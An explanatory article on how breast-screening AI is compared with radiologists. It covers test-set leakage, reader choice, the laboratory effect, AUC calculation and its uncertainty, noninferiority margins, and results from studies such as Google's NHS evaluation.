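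A model also has an unfair advantage if its developers trained it on mammograms of women in the test set. Checking for identical images isn't enough, since two mammograms of the same woman taken years apart can look very similar. Cushnan and colleagues drew their cases from a British image database that records which images it has shared with which companies, and they removed every woman whose images the developer had received. Removing these women can't rule out an advantage from training on images of other women at the same hospital, taken with the same machines and processed in the same way.

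Developers can also gain an advantage by using the test data to make choices. In an international competition, the organisers combined the eight best AI systems and tested the combination on the same Swedish mammograms they had used to pick the eight. That favoured the software, although the first radiologist still had higher specificity at the same sensitivity. Researchers often use the test data to set a model's threshold, as Kühl and colleagues did. This can't change the AUC, but it can make the model's sensitivity and specificity look better than they would at a new clinic. The remedy is to fix the model and threshold before testing, which only one of the 12 studies in Freeman and colleagues' review did. Even then, the threshold may be wrong for the clinic that uses it.

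### Which radiologists to compare with

The result also depends on which radiologists the model is compared with. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, the 28 radiologists had specificities ranging from 34% to 85%. Those who routinely read mammograms averaged 66% and the others 56%, with almost identical sensitivity. At that sensitivity, a model with a specificity of 60% would do better than the second group but worse than the first. One Chinese system in Castelo Branco and colleagues' review had an AUC of 0.778, higher than a junior radiologist's (0.564) but lower than a senior specialist's (0.904).

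In programmes with double reading, researchers also choose between one reader and the combined decision. The Danish readers had these results:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 63.5% | 97.7% |
| Second reader | 67.8% | 98.0% |
| Combined decision | 74.0% | 97.8% |
| AI, at the first reader's specificity | 62.6% | 97.7% |

The AI matched the first reader but did worse than the second reader and the combined decision. Radiologists with under five years' experience did more than half of the first readings, while people with at least ten years' experience did about two-thirds of the second readings.

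Combining readers can also make human performance look better than any one person's. Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues (2023), in *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI*, recruited radiologists to read images online. For mammography, general radiologists had an AUC of 0.94 and breast specialists 0.96, against 0.89 for AI. But the human score for each case was the median of several people's ratings, which cancels out some individual mistakes. These AUCs therefore describe a panel, and few clinics can have a panel read every mammogram. (The AI score was also an average, but of only two systems.)

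The most relevant comparator is the reader the model would replace. Kelly and colleagues chose the first reader as their main comparator because they considered this the fairest test against a typical human reader. At four of their five services, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, so the second reading wasn't independent. But a model that matches the first reader could still make the combined decision worse, for instance if it misses the same cancers as the second reader.

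### Reading in a laboratory

Reader studies and comparisons with original clinical decisions have produced very different results. Freeman and colleagues found that in three studies with 79,910 women, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than the original radiologist. In five small studies with 1,086 women, all five systems did better than radiologists reading mammograms in a laboratory. The software and cases also differed, so the setting may not explain the contrast. Newer systems, including Google's in the NHS, have also done better against clinical decisions.

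In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists reread, in a laboratory, mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others new to them. On average, the radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic (P = 0.035) and had differed less from one another there (P < 0.01). A model gives an image the same score in either setting, so a laboratory comparison would favour the model.

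A later test was more reassuring. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, asked ten expert readers in Australia to reread 200 of their own cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement with the original decisions was 0.72 to 0.73 when readers had earlier mammograms to look at, and 0.69 for a different group of readers who didn't have them. Experts who read one set twice under identical conditions agreed with themselves at 0.77, so the test conditions made only a modest difference.

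Accuracy tended to be higher in the test than in the clinic, the opposite of the earlier result. Soh and colleagues point out that readers in earlier studies had extra help in the clinic, such as detection software or ultrasound, that they lacked in the laboratory.

The choice of cases may be another reason. Each Australian set was meant to contain ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten that the same reader had missed, which fixed clinical sensitivity at about 50%. Experts who hadn't made those errors found 70% of the cancers in one set, so some improvement on a second reading was likely in any setting. One study had nine readers and the other had ten, so the size and even the direction of the laboratory effect remain uncertain.

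Enrichment may also change how people read. In the laboratory studies that van Winkel and colleagues drew on, readers wanted to recall 43.2% of cases on average, although they were told to read as they would in screening. Many of those cases were cancers, but the recall rate was still higher than the share of cancers in any of the sets. Readers who know that a test contains many cancers, or notice it as they go, may be more willing to recall cases.

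Readers in these studies often have less information than they would at work. Arzamasov and colleagues gave their volunteers each woman's age but no medical history or earlier reports, so that people and software would have similar information. This is a reasonable way to compare skill at reading a single examination, but it is less useful for deciding whether to replace a radiologist, who can normally check whether a suspicious area was already there three years ago.

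How much earlier mammograms help is unclear. In *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, eight readers were significantly more accurate on architectural distortions, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, when they had earlier mammograms, but not on other abnormalities. The NHS data suggest a larger effect on false alarms. The first reader recalled 11.8% of women at their first screen, when there were no earlier images to compare, and about 4.5% at later screens. Google's system, which scores only the four current images, recalled 7.1% at first screens and about 6.4% at later ones. National targets allow more recalls at first screens, so earlier images don't account for the whole drop in the first reader's recall rate. Still, a reader study that withholds earlier images probably makes radiologists raise more false alarms than they would at work.

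Using radiologists' original clinical decisions avoids the laboratory effect and ensures that they had all their usual information, but it brings back verification bias. A reader study can instead provide earlier mammograms and patient history and include fewer cancers, though the readers will still know that no patient depends on their answers.

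## How AUC is computed for a model and for a radiologist

Once researchers have chosen the cases and the reference standard, they can compute a model's AUC by counting. A radiologist's AUC is harder to compute because radiologists don't normally give scores. The method researchers use to work around this can change the result by as much as the difference they are trying to measure between the model and the radiologist.

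### Counting pairs

Suppose a model scores seven women. The three with cancer get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the four without it get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a woman with cancer and a woman without. The cancer scored 0.9 ranks above all four of the other women, and the one scored 0.6 ranks above three. The one scored 0.4 ranks above two and ties with one, which counts as half. The total is 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5 pairs out of 12, so the AUC is 0.79. (Statisticians call the 9.5 a Mann–Whitney *U*.)

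The ROC curve gives the same answer. Lowering the threshold one score at a time produces these points:

| Flag scores of at least | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | 3/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.2 | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | 3/3 | 4/4 |

Each woman without cancer corresponds to a strip of the plot that is 1/4 wide and as high as the share of cancers that score above her. For the woman at 0.7, the height is 1/3. For the woman at 0.4, the curve slopes from 2/3 to 3/3 because she ties with one of the three cancers, so the average height is 2.5/3. The last two strips have a height of 1. The area is ¼ × (1/3 + 2.5/3 + 1 + 1), which is 9.5/12 again.

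AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring them turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.4 into 0.16 but doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays at 0.79.

Rounding is different because it can make different scores equal. Suppose a clinic records only whether each score was above 0.5. Two of the three cancers are above it, and so is one of the four other women. Six pairs are now in the right order, five are tied and one is wrong. Counting each tie as half, the total is 8.5 out of 12, so the AUC has dropped to 0.71 even though the model hasn't changed.

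As a rough guide, the tutorial *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics* rates an AUC of 0.9 or more as excellent and 0.8 to 0.9 as good. These grades aren't reliable for comparing mammography studies, because some have much harder cases than others.

### How a radiologist gets a curve

A radiologist who recalls 12% of women will normally find more cancers than an equally skilled colleague who recalls 4%, so their sensitivities alone can't show who reads better. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, give this as a reason to evaluate radiologists with ROC curves. People's thresholds vary with their temperament, how common the disease is, and the drawbacks and benefits they have in mind.

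In American screening between 1996 and 2004, for example, recall rates and radiologists' sensitivity rose while their specificity fell. Their AUC, calculated from BI-RADS categories, rose from 0.869 to 0.891, according to AuntMinnie's *Screening mammography sensitivity is improving study shows*. This suggests that radiologists had become better at distinguishing cancers from other findings, as well as more willing to recall patients.

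BI-RADS categories from ordinary reports give a curve with only a few points, as they did in Milwaukee. In a reader study, researchers can ask radiologists for finer ratings. Van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, had 18 American radiologists read 240 tomosynthesis examinations and give each finding a level of suspicion. The researchers built the curves from these levels and used BI-RADS categories separately to calculate sensitivity and specificity.

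A radiologist's suspicion scores may not match her decisions, though. In *Binary and multi-category ratings in a laboratory observer performance study*, nine radiologists gave 155 mammograms both a recall decision and a score from 0 to 100. The researchers could then measure how far each radiologist's recall decisions fell from her own curve at the same specificity. Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, made a similar comparison with CT scans of the colon and found that some readers' results differed between their yes-or-no reports and their confidence scores.

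Researchers then have to join the points. Straight lines give the same answer as counting pairs. A smooth curve usually relies on the binormal model, which assumes that some stretching of the scale would turn the scores of women with and without cancer into two bell curves. The sensitivity at any false-positive rate is then

sensitivity = Φ(*a* + *b*Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, *a* measures how far apart the two bell curves are, and *b* compares their widths. The area is Φ(*a*/√(1 + *b*²)).

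The AUC can depend on whether the points are joined with straight lines or fitted with a curve. From the same radiologists' data, Mastrianni and colleagues got an AUC of 0.934 without fitting a curve and 0.921 with one. That difference is half of the 0.026 by which the Wisconsin network beat its radiologists. In *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) found a worse problem in the colon scans. Readers' confidence scores bunched around two values, so most of the area lay under parts of the curve where there were no patients, and the AUC depended on the fitting method.

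### What a coarse scale costs

Take a model and a radiologist with exactly the same ability, each with a true AUC of 0.90 on a binormal curve with *b* = 1. The model's full range of scores gives it 0.90. With straight lines between the points, the radiologist's AUC depends on what she writes down:

| What the radiologist records | Points on her curve | Her AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A very fine suspicion score | Many | 0.90 |
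| One of five categories | 4 | 0.88 |
| Recall or no recall | 1 | 0.80 |

The cut-offs between the five categories flag 1%, 5%, 10% and 30% of women without cancer, and the recall decision flags 10%. With no advantage in skill, the model would have an AUC 0.02 higher than the radiologist's if the five categories were used, and 0.10 higher if only the recall decision were used. The 0.02 difference is close to the Wisconsin gap. The Milwaukee radiologists used six categories and had a higher AUC, so the calculation doesn't explain their result, but the scale alone can produce a gap of about 0.02.

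Radiologists can have a higher AUC than software even when they score on a coarser scale. Arzamasov and colleagues found this when they compared radiologists using a five-point scale with software scoring in steps of 0.01. They used smooth curves, which can recover some of the area lost when points are joined by straight lines.

Averaging the sensitivities and specificities of several radiologists' yes-or-no decisions also understates their skill. Suppose one radiologist has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and another has 89% and 75%. Both points can lie on the same binormal ROC curve, so the radiologists may be equally skilled. Their average sensitivity is 74.5% and their average specificity is 85%, but a reader on that curve with a specificity of 85% would have a sensitivity of about 81%. A model no better than either radiologist would therefore seem to find about six more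 of every hundred cancers than the "average radiologist" at the same specificity.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with AI relied on averages of this kind. They recommend a summary ROC curve, a method from meta-analysis that fits one curve through all the readers' points. They tried it on several well-known studies, mostly by estimating the points by eye from published figures. In a study of 22 dermatologists, the average dermatologist fell below the model's curve, but the dermatologists' summary curve had an area of 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the model's. In a study of Google's mammography system, the average reader fell below the 95% confidence band of the readers' own summary curve.

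Screening services monitor how often readers recall women, so the readers' points tend to lie close together. Most of the summary curve is then extrapolated, which makes the total area under it less trustworthy than the curve near those points.

### One yes-or-no point

If a study has only a single yes-or-no result for each woman, the straight-line "curve" goes from the bottom left corner to one point and from there to the top right. The area follows from counting pairs. A pair is in the right order when the reader flags the woman with cancer and not the other one, and it is a tie when she flags both or neither. With sensitivity *S* and specificity *P*,

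AUC = *SP* + ½[*S*(1 − *P*) + (1 − *S*)*P*] = (*S* + *P*)/2

The line from the point to the top right corner shows the results a clinic would get by also recalling, at random, some of the women the reader had cleared. So (*S* + *P*)/2 is the AUC of a reader who can't tell which of the cleared women are more likely to have cancer. Most readers can tell to some extent, so (*S* + *P*)/2 usually understates their AUC. It also equals the reader's accuracy in a sample where half the women have cancer. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* proves that the full AUC is at least as high as that accuracy at the best threshold.

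Kwon, Chang and colleagues (2024) appear to have used this method in a Korean study, *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*. They ran software from Lunit, a company where some of them work, on the mammograms of 89,855 women and compared its results with the original reports of six radiologists. They counted the AI's result as positive if it gave either breast a score of at least 10%, and a radiologist's as positive if the radiologist had chosen BI-RADS category 0, 3, 4 or 5.

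| | Radiologists | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged, out of 143 | 100 | 96 |
| Sensitivity | 69.9% | 67.1% |
| Specificity | 77.6% | 93.0% |
| (*S* + *P*)/2 | 0.738 | 0.801 |
| Reported AUC | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Kwon and colleagues don't describe how they got from these results to a curve, but they almost certainly calculated each AUC as (*S* + *P*)/2. All 14 AUCs they report, for all the women and for groups with different breast density, match that formula to two decimal places. The reported P value of 0.004 also fits. Radiologists alone flagged 21 of the cancers and the AI alone flagged 17, and a paired test on the yes-or-no results gives P of about 0.0035.

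Both sides had one point each, so the method didn't unfairly favor the AI by giving it a finer scale, but it discarded the AI's scores and most of the BI-RADS categories. The resulting 0.80 therefore isn't comparable with AUCs from studies that used full scores. Drawing the simplest binormal curve (*b* = 1) through each point gives 0.82 for the radiologists and 0.91 for the AI, a larger gap than the straight-line method gives. But if the cancers that the AI missed were invisible on the images, lowering its threshold would detect them only by chance, and the straight line would be more accurate.

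The gap also depends on the women in the data being at their first screen. The radiologists recalled 22.5% of them, but the recall rate fell to 11.0% when Kwon and colleagues added later mammograms. If sensitivity stayed the same, that drop alone would raise the radiologists' AUC to about 0.79.

A single AUC hides the trade-off here. The radiologists found four more cancers, which could easily be chance, and raised about 13,800 more false alarms. Averaging sensitivity and specificity gives a percentage point of each the same weight. In this study, a point of sensitivity is 1.4 cancers and a point of specificity is 897 women, so one missed cancer counts the same as 627 false alarms. Nobody chose that ratio. It depends on the share of women who have cancer, and in an enriched test set where a quarter of them do, one missed cancer would count the same as three false alarms.

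### How uncertain an AUC is

A different sample of women would give a somewhat different AUC. Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 for the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation. It needs only the AUC, *A*, and the numbers of cases with cancer (*n*₁) and without it (*n*₀):

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)

*Q*₁ is the chance that two random cancers both score above one random case without cancer, which the formula approximates as *A*/(2 − *A*). *Q*₂ is the chance that one random cancer scores above both of two random cases without cancer, which the formula approximates as 2*A*²/(1 + *A*).

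For the Wisconsin network, *A* is 0.965, *n*₁ is 510 and *n*₀ is 61,709. That makes *Q*₁ 0.9324, *Q*₂ 0.9478 and *A*² 0.9312. The three terms in the square brackets come to 0.03, 0.58 and 1,023.5. Dividing their sum by 31.5 million and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0057. The same steps give 0.0074 for the radiologists.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of cancers. With 510 benign findings instead of 61,709, the network's standard error would be hardly any larger, at 0.0059. A study's total number of mammograms is therefore a poor guide to how precise its AUC is.

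Ayer and colleagues gave the network's AUC as 0.965 ± 0.001 and the radiologists' as 0.939 ± 0.011, without defining the ± in their abstract. Neither ± value matches the standard error. The network's ±0.001 is less than a fifth of the standard error, so it can't be the uncertainty from having only 510 cancers. It doesn't look like the spread between the ten parts of the cross-validation either, since each part had about 51 cancers and the formula would predict a spread of about 0.018. It may be the variation between repeated training runs on the same data, but that is a guess.

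The gap between the network and the radiologists still looks too large to be chance. For AUCs from two separate samples, the usual test divides the difference by its standard error, as *A comparison of per sample global scaling and per gene normalization methods* does with genetic data:

*z* = (*A*₁ − *A*₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For the Wisconsin figures, *z* is 2.8 and P is about 0.005. But the network and the radiologists judged the same findings, so an unusually easy sample would have raised both AUCs. A correlation of only 0.3 between the two AUCs would bring P below 0.001, which matches the reported result. The real correlation was probably higher, because the network used the radiologist's category.

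All these calculations treat the 62,219 findings as independent, although they came from 18,270 women. The Hanley–McNeil formula may understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*.

### Testing a difference between people and a model

DeLong's test deals with the correlation by using the individual cases. In the example with seven women, the three cancers score above 100%, 75% and 62.5% of the women without cancer (counting the tie as half), and the average of these shares is the AUC. The test calculates such a share for every cancer, once from the model's scores and once from the radiologist's, and takes the difference. It does the same for every woman without cancer, using the share of cancers that score above her. Then

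SE² of the difference in AUC = *s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₀²/*n*₀

where *s*₁² and *s*₀² are the variances of those differences among women with and without cancer. A cancer that is equally hard for the model and the radiologist adds little to the variance.

This accounts for chance variation in which women were in the study, but not in which radiologists were. Arzamasov and colleagues' analysis had the same limitation because it ignored differences between individual radiologists. They used DeLong's method for the confidence intervals and a permutation test for the P values. Their P values therefore apply to the particular group of radiologists they recruited.

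The method of Obuchowski and Rockette covers both sources of luck. It starts with a separate AUC for each radiologist under each condition, for instance reading with AI support and without. An analysis of variance then splits these AUCs into an effect of the condition, an effect of the radiologist, an interaction between the two, and an error from the choice of cases. The errors are correlated, since everyone reads the same cases. For *J* radiologists working under one condition,

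variance of the average AUC = [σ²(readers) + σ²(cases) + (*J* − 1) × Cov] / *J*

where σ²(readers) is the variance in true skill, σ²(cases) is the chance variation in one radiologist's AUC, and Cov is the part of that variation that any two radiologists share. As *J* grows, the first two terms fade away and Cov remains. Recruiting more radiologists can't make up for a small set of cases.

In the tomosynthesis study, each radiologist's AUC had a standard error of about 0.03. Averaging 18 radiologists would have cut this to 0.007 if their errors had been independent. But all 18 judged the same 71 breasts with cancer, so their errors were correlated, and the confidence interval that van Winkel and colleagues report for the average, 0.799 to 0.867, implies a standard error of about 0.017.

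Leaving the readers out of the calculation can produce a false finding. A well-known study of pneumonia on chest X-rays compared a model with four radiologists and reported a significantly better score for the model. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated the radiologists' summary AUC at 0.73, with a confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.83, which includes the model's 0.77.

### Noninferiority margins

Many developers only want to show that a model is about as good as radiologists. To do this, researchers set a margin in advance and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference in AUC (model minus radiologists) is above the negative of that margin. A P value above 0.05 can't show that the model is about as good, since a small study may miss a large difference.

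Van Winkel and colleagues set a non-inferiority margin of 0.05. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.840, and the radiologists reading without it averaged 0.833. The confidence interval for the difference, AI minus radiologists, ran from −0.048 to 0.062. Its lower limit was just above −0.05, so the AI narrowly met the criterion for non-inferiority. Individual radiologists' AUCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.898, and the AI's was higher than those of ten of the 18.

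A margin of 0.05 is wide, almost twice the difference that counted as a clear advantage for the Wisconsin network. On a binormal curve with *b* = 1, a fall in AUC from 0.833 to 0.783 would reduce sensitivity at 90% specificity from 53% to 43%. Few screening programmes would consider a reader who found ten fewer cancers in every hundred to be "not worse". Both sensitivities are low because van Winkel and colleagues deliberately chose subtle cancers.

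### Thresholds nobody would use

*Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains that the AUC is also the average sensitivity over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Nearly nine-tenths of that range lies above 12%, the highest recall rate that American experts accept, so most of the average comes from thresholds that no screening programme would use.

This does the most damage when two curves cross. Suppose two models have curves made of straight lines through these points:

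| | Sensitivity at a 5% false-positive rate | Sensitivity at a 25% false-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78% | 82.6% | 0.865 |
| Model B | 50% | 90% | 0.865 |

Models A and B have equal AUCs, but in screening Model A would find 28 more of every 100 cancers than Model B. Model B might be better for women already facing a biopsy, for whom a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary test. *Calibrating multiplex serology for Helicobacter pylori* also objects that comparing two classifiers by AUC weighs missed cases against false alarms differently for each classifier.

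Defenders of the AUC point out that thresholds can change after a study ends. Metz, in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, calls ROC analysis the most comprehensive description of diagnostic accuracy available, because it estimates every combination of sensitivity and specificity a test can provide. A Dutch programme aiming to recall 2% of women and an American clinic recalling 10% can both use the same curve. This is a good argument for publishing the curve but a weaker one for reducing it to its area, unless one curve is above the other throughout, in which case the better test has the larger area.

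Partial AUC is a compromise. It is the area over a chosen range of false-positive rates, from *f*₁ to *f*₂:

pAUC = ∫ sensitivity d(false-positive rate), from *f*₁ to *f*₂

Dividing the partial AUC by *f*₂ − *f*₁ gives the average sensitivity within the range. For false-positive rates from 0 to 10%, this average is 59% for Model A and 40% for Model B. Mastrianni and colleagues use partial AUC because part of the usual curve doesn't exist when software clears some women before any radiologist sees them. The combined false-positive rate then can't exceed the software's own.

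Researchers need to choose the range before they see the results, or they can pick one that favors their model. A narrow range also uses less of the data. If a radiologist has only one or two points inside it, the partial area depends heavily on how the researchers join the points.

Comparing sensitivities at the same specificity avoids that problem. Researchers set the model's threshold so that its specificity equals the radiologists', as Kühl and colleagues did with the Danish screenings, and then compare how many cancers each finds. They can also match sensitivity and compare specificity. Ayer and colleagues note in their review that when this was done in Baker's biopsy study, the specificities differed significantly (P < 0.01), although the AUCs did not. Kwon and colleagues had the scores to match specificity for the Korean women. Lowering the AI's threshold until its specificity fell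 to the radiologists' level of 77.6% would have shown whether it found more cancers than they did for the same number of false alarms.

Halligan and colleagues prefer net benefit, which requires an explicit judgment of how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer. If that number is *k*, net benefit is the number of cancers found minus 1/*k* for each false alarm. On the Korean figures, the AI has the higher net benefit unless *k* is above about 3,450. But that threshold assumes the radiologists find four more cancers than the AI. Allowing for chance, the true difference in a group of this size could be as large as 16, which would lower the threshold to about 860.

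## How image-reading AI has scored against radiologists

Since 2019, researchers have run many studies comparing radiologists with classifiers that work directly from the mammogram. Most of the studies call these classifiers "AI". The results conflict. In one well-known study the AI's AUC was more than 0.11 above the radiologists' average, and in another it was 0.10 below.

### Early results in favour of AI

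Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues published one of the first large comparisons in 2019. It covered 2,652 examinations, with extra cancers added, and 101 radiologists from seven countries. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI's AUC as 0.840 and the radiologists' average as 0.814. The gap of 0.026 suggests that the AI was about as good as an average radiologist on test cases. Many of the 101 were probably better than the AI, since individual radiologists' AUCs often differ by much more than that.

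A year later, *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) reported a much larger gap for a system from Google. In a reader study, the system outperformed all six radiologists, and its AUC was 0.115 higher than their average. On screening mammograms from the United States, it cut the false-positive rate by 5.7 percentage points and the false-negative rate by 9.4. On British mammograms, the reductions were only 1.2 and 2.7 points, so the result with six readers is a poor guide to what the system would add in the NHS.

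The study also simulated British double reading with the AI as the second reader. The combined results were noninferior to those of standard double reading, and the human second reader's workload fell by 88%.

### The dispute over reproducing Google's result

Google did not publish the system's code. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) objected to this in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature* nine months after the study appeared there. They accepted that the study showed AI's potential for breast screening, but argued that it had little scientific value without the code and fuller details of the methods. Benjamin Haibe-Kains, who studies computational genomics, also called the work "a very exciting study that has nothing to do with science", according to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a review that recounts the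 dispute.

The Google researchers said their supplementary methods were detailed enough for others to repeat the work with freely available software. The critics answered that written descriptions can hide much complexity, and that small differences in code can greatly affect how a model trains and scores.

They also disagreed about data. McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, argued that widely releasing medical images changes the balance of risk and benefit for patients, which is why large sets of mammograms with known outcomes are rarely public. This is a reasonable defence of keeping the images private, but it doesn't cover the code, which a company can publish without releasing any patient's mammogram. The critics asked researchers to share code, models and computing environments in *Scientists voice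 concerns call for transparency and reproducibility in AI research*, a statement from UHN, the hospital network where Haibe-Kains works.

The 2020 result may be correct even though outsiders can't reproduce it. The later NHS evaluation makes it more believable, because an updated version of the same system again did well, this time on many more women. But Google employees took part in that study too, and it did not test the original system.

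One response was to make models easier for outsiders to test. *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (2021) describes an open collection of models with software that automatically installs each one, runs it on a chosen set of mammograms and calculates the same performance measures for all of them. A hospital could use it to compare models on its own mammograms without releasing the images. This only works for models that developers are willing to share.

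### Results in favour of radiologists

The Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge drew more than 1,100 participants from 44 countries, and its organisers combined the eight best entries. None of the AI models outperformed the radiologists, but combining AI with one radiologist's assessment improved accuracy, so the models provided information that the radiologist's assessment lacked.

Ciurescu and colleagues give the competition's AUC as 0.858 on 144,231 American examinations and 0.903 on the Swedish ones. Both are higher than the 0.840 achieved by an AI that slightly outperformed 101 radiologists in 2019. The same AUC can therefore be above the radiologists' performance in one study and below it in another, depending on the cases and the radiologists who read them.

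A 2021 *BMJ* review by Freeman and colleagues was sceptical for similar reasons. In the three large studies it covered, almost all of the 36 AI systems did worse than the original radiologist, and all did worse than two or more radiologists deciding together. However, most of the 36 were entries in the DREAM competition, so the count reflects that competition more than the commercial systems of the time.

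A 2023 study by Marinovich and colleagues in Western Australia had the largest gap in the radiologists' favour. According to Ciurescu and colleagues, the AI had an AUC of 0.830, compared with 0.930 for the radiologists who had interpreted the same screens. Verification bias may account for part of the gap.

That bias can't explain the results of the online benchmark by Arzamasov and colleagues, in which general radiologists and breast specialists both had higher AUCs than the AI. At the thresholds the researchers chose, the AI and the general radiologists had almost the same specificity (95% and 96%), but the AI found 71% of the abnormal cases, compared with 85% for the radiologists.

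The benchmark was small, though. It began with 269 mammograms from Moscow clinics, and the main comparison used 151 after exclusions. The researchers dropped any case that most readers had marked as undecided, which favoured the radiologists by removing some of the cases people found hardest. The mammography figures also don't establish the researchers' claim that AI was more accurate than novice radiologists. General radiologists with up to a year's experience had an AUC of 0.91, based on only 15 cases, and novice breast specialists had an AUC of 0.85, based on only 13.

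### The NHS evaluation

The retrospective part of AIMS, the NHS evaluation of Google's system by Kelly and colleagues, included 115,973 women with 39 months of follow-up, making it much larger than any of the reader studies. The researchers chose a threshold for each of the five services beforehand, using earlier mammograms from other women.

| | AI | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
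| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women flagged | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |

Over the whole group, the AI flagged about 210 more cancers than the first reader and raised about 1,000 more false alarms. Its net benefit is higher than the first reader's if flagging one more cancer is worth at least five false alarms. Most screening programmes would probably accept that rate if an assessment clinic could have found the extra cancers at the time.

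The AI's lower specificity still counted as noninferior because the researchers had set a margin of five percentage points. The first reader's false-positive rate was 4.8%, so this generous margin would have let an AI raise almost twice as many false alarms and still meet the criterion. Kelly and colleagues themselves point out that a small difference in specificity can mean a large difference in false positives.

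Long follow-up also had a large effect on the result. The AI flagged roughly 1,080 cancers, about 280 of which the NHS found only later, either between screening rounds or at the next round. Counting only cancers found at the original screening gives the AI an AUC of 0.978 but leaves out those 280.

The AI flagged a quarter of the later cancers. Flagging women at random at the same false-positive rate would have picked up about 6% of these cancers, so luck can explain only a small part of the result. Some flags may still have reflected a generally higher risk of cancer rather than a visible tumour.

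A more sensitive reader may also find more cancers that would never have harmed the woman. AIMS showed little sign of this. The AI detected 55% of invasive cancers and high-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, while the first reader detected 44%. The gap was smaller for less dangerous cancers, of which the AI detected 53% and the first reader 47%.

The AI did especially well on women attending for the first time. It recalled far fewer of them than the first reader and flagged slightly more cancers (10.0 per 1,000 compared with 9.19), although the difference in cancers flagged could be due to chance. At later screens it flagged more cancers but also recalled more women. The retrospective study therefore gives good evidence that the AI could rank NHS mammograms at least as well as a typical first reader. It gives weaker evidence about false alarms, because in the live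 phase of AIMS the AI recalled far too many women at the initial thresholds.

### Marking the right place

Researchers can score a reader by woman, by breast or by lesion (the individual abnormality). Scoring by woman gives credit for recalling someone with cancer, whatever the reason. Scoring by breast requires the reader to flag the correct side. Scoring by lesion gives credit only if the reader marks the cancer itself.

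*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of scoring an AI and 1,258 NHS readers: by breast and by lesion. The readers included 692 radiologists and 501 radiographers with advanced training. They had read the cases for PERFORMS, a scheme that checks NHS readers' performance by regularly giving them sets of 60 difficult cases. The study used ten sets, with 1,200 breasts in all, of which 318 contained a total of 328 separate cancers.

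An expert radiologist had outlined each cancer on the images. To score by lesion, a computer program used the suspicion score of a reader's mark only if the mark fell inside the outline. If no mark did, the cancer got the lowest possible score, even if the reader had marked something else in the same breast. Breasts without cancer kept their overall score because they had no correct place to mark.

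| | AI | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| AUC by breast | 0.942 | 0.878 |
| AUC by lesion | 0.929 | 0.851 |
| Sensitivity by breast, at equal specificity | 92.1% | 87.5% |
| Sensitivity by lesion, at equal specificity | 90.9% | 83.2% |

The AI and the human readers both scored lower when they had to mark the cancer, but the readers' scores fell further, so the AI's lead grew.

One case shows why the location matters. A woman had a 17-millimetre cancer visible in only one of the two views. The AI marked it but scored it 7, below the threshold of 10, while only 9% of the human readers failed to mark and recall it. The AI gave its highest score, 15, to a spot behind the nipple that almost no human reader had considered suspicious. When results are scored by breast, the AI's recall of this woman counts as correct, but in a clinic the mark behind the nipple could have led to a biopsy of healthy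 tissue.

The AI gave conflicting results by breast and by lesion in only five breasts, and it failed to mark 13 of the 328 cancers. Most of those 13 were hard for people too, with a median human error rate of 63%. The scoring ignored any mark outside the outline in a breast with cancer, so an AI or a person could mark extra places there without penalty.

The AI's lead in AUC is probably overstated. The human readers chose from five grades, while the AI scored from 0 to 100, and the researchers joined the points on each ROC curve with straight lines, which favours the finer scale. The difference in scales can't explain the whole lead, because the AI also found more cancers at equal specificity. But that comparison averages human readers with different thresholds, which also understates their skill. When the results were analysed by breast, the difference in sensitivity fell just short of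 statistical significance (P = 0.051).

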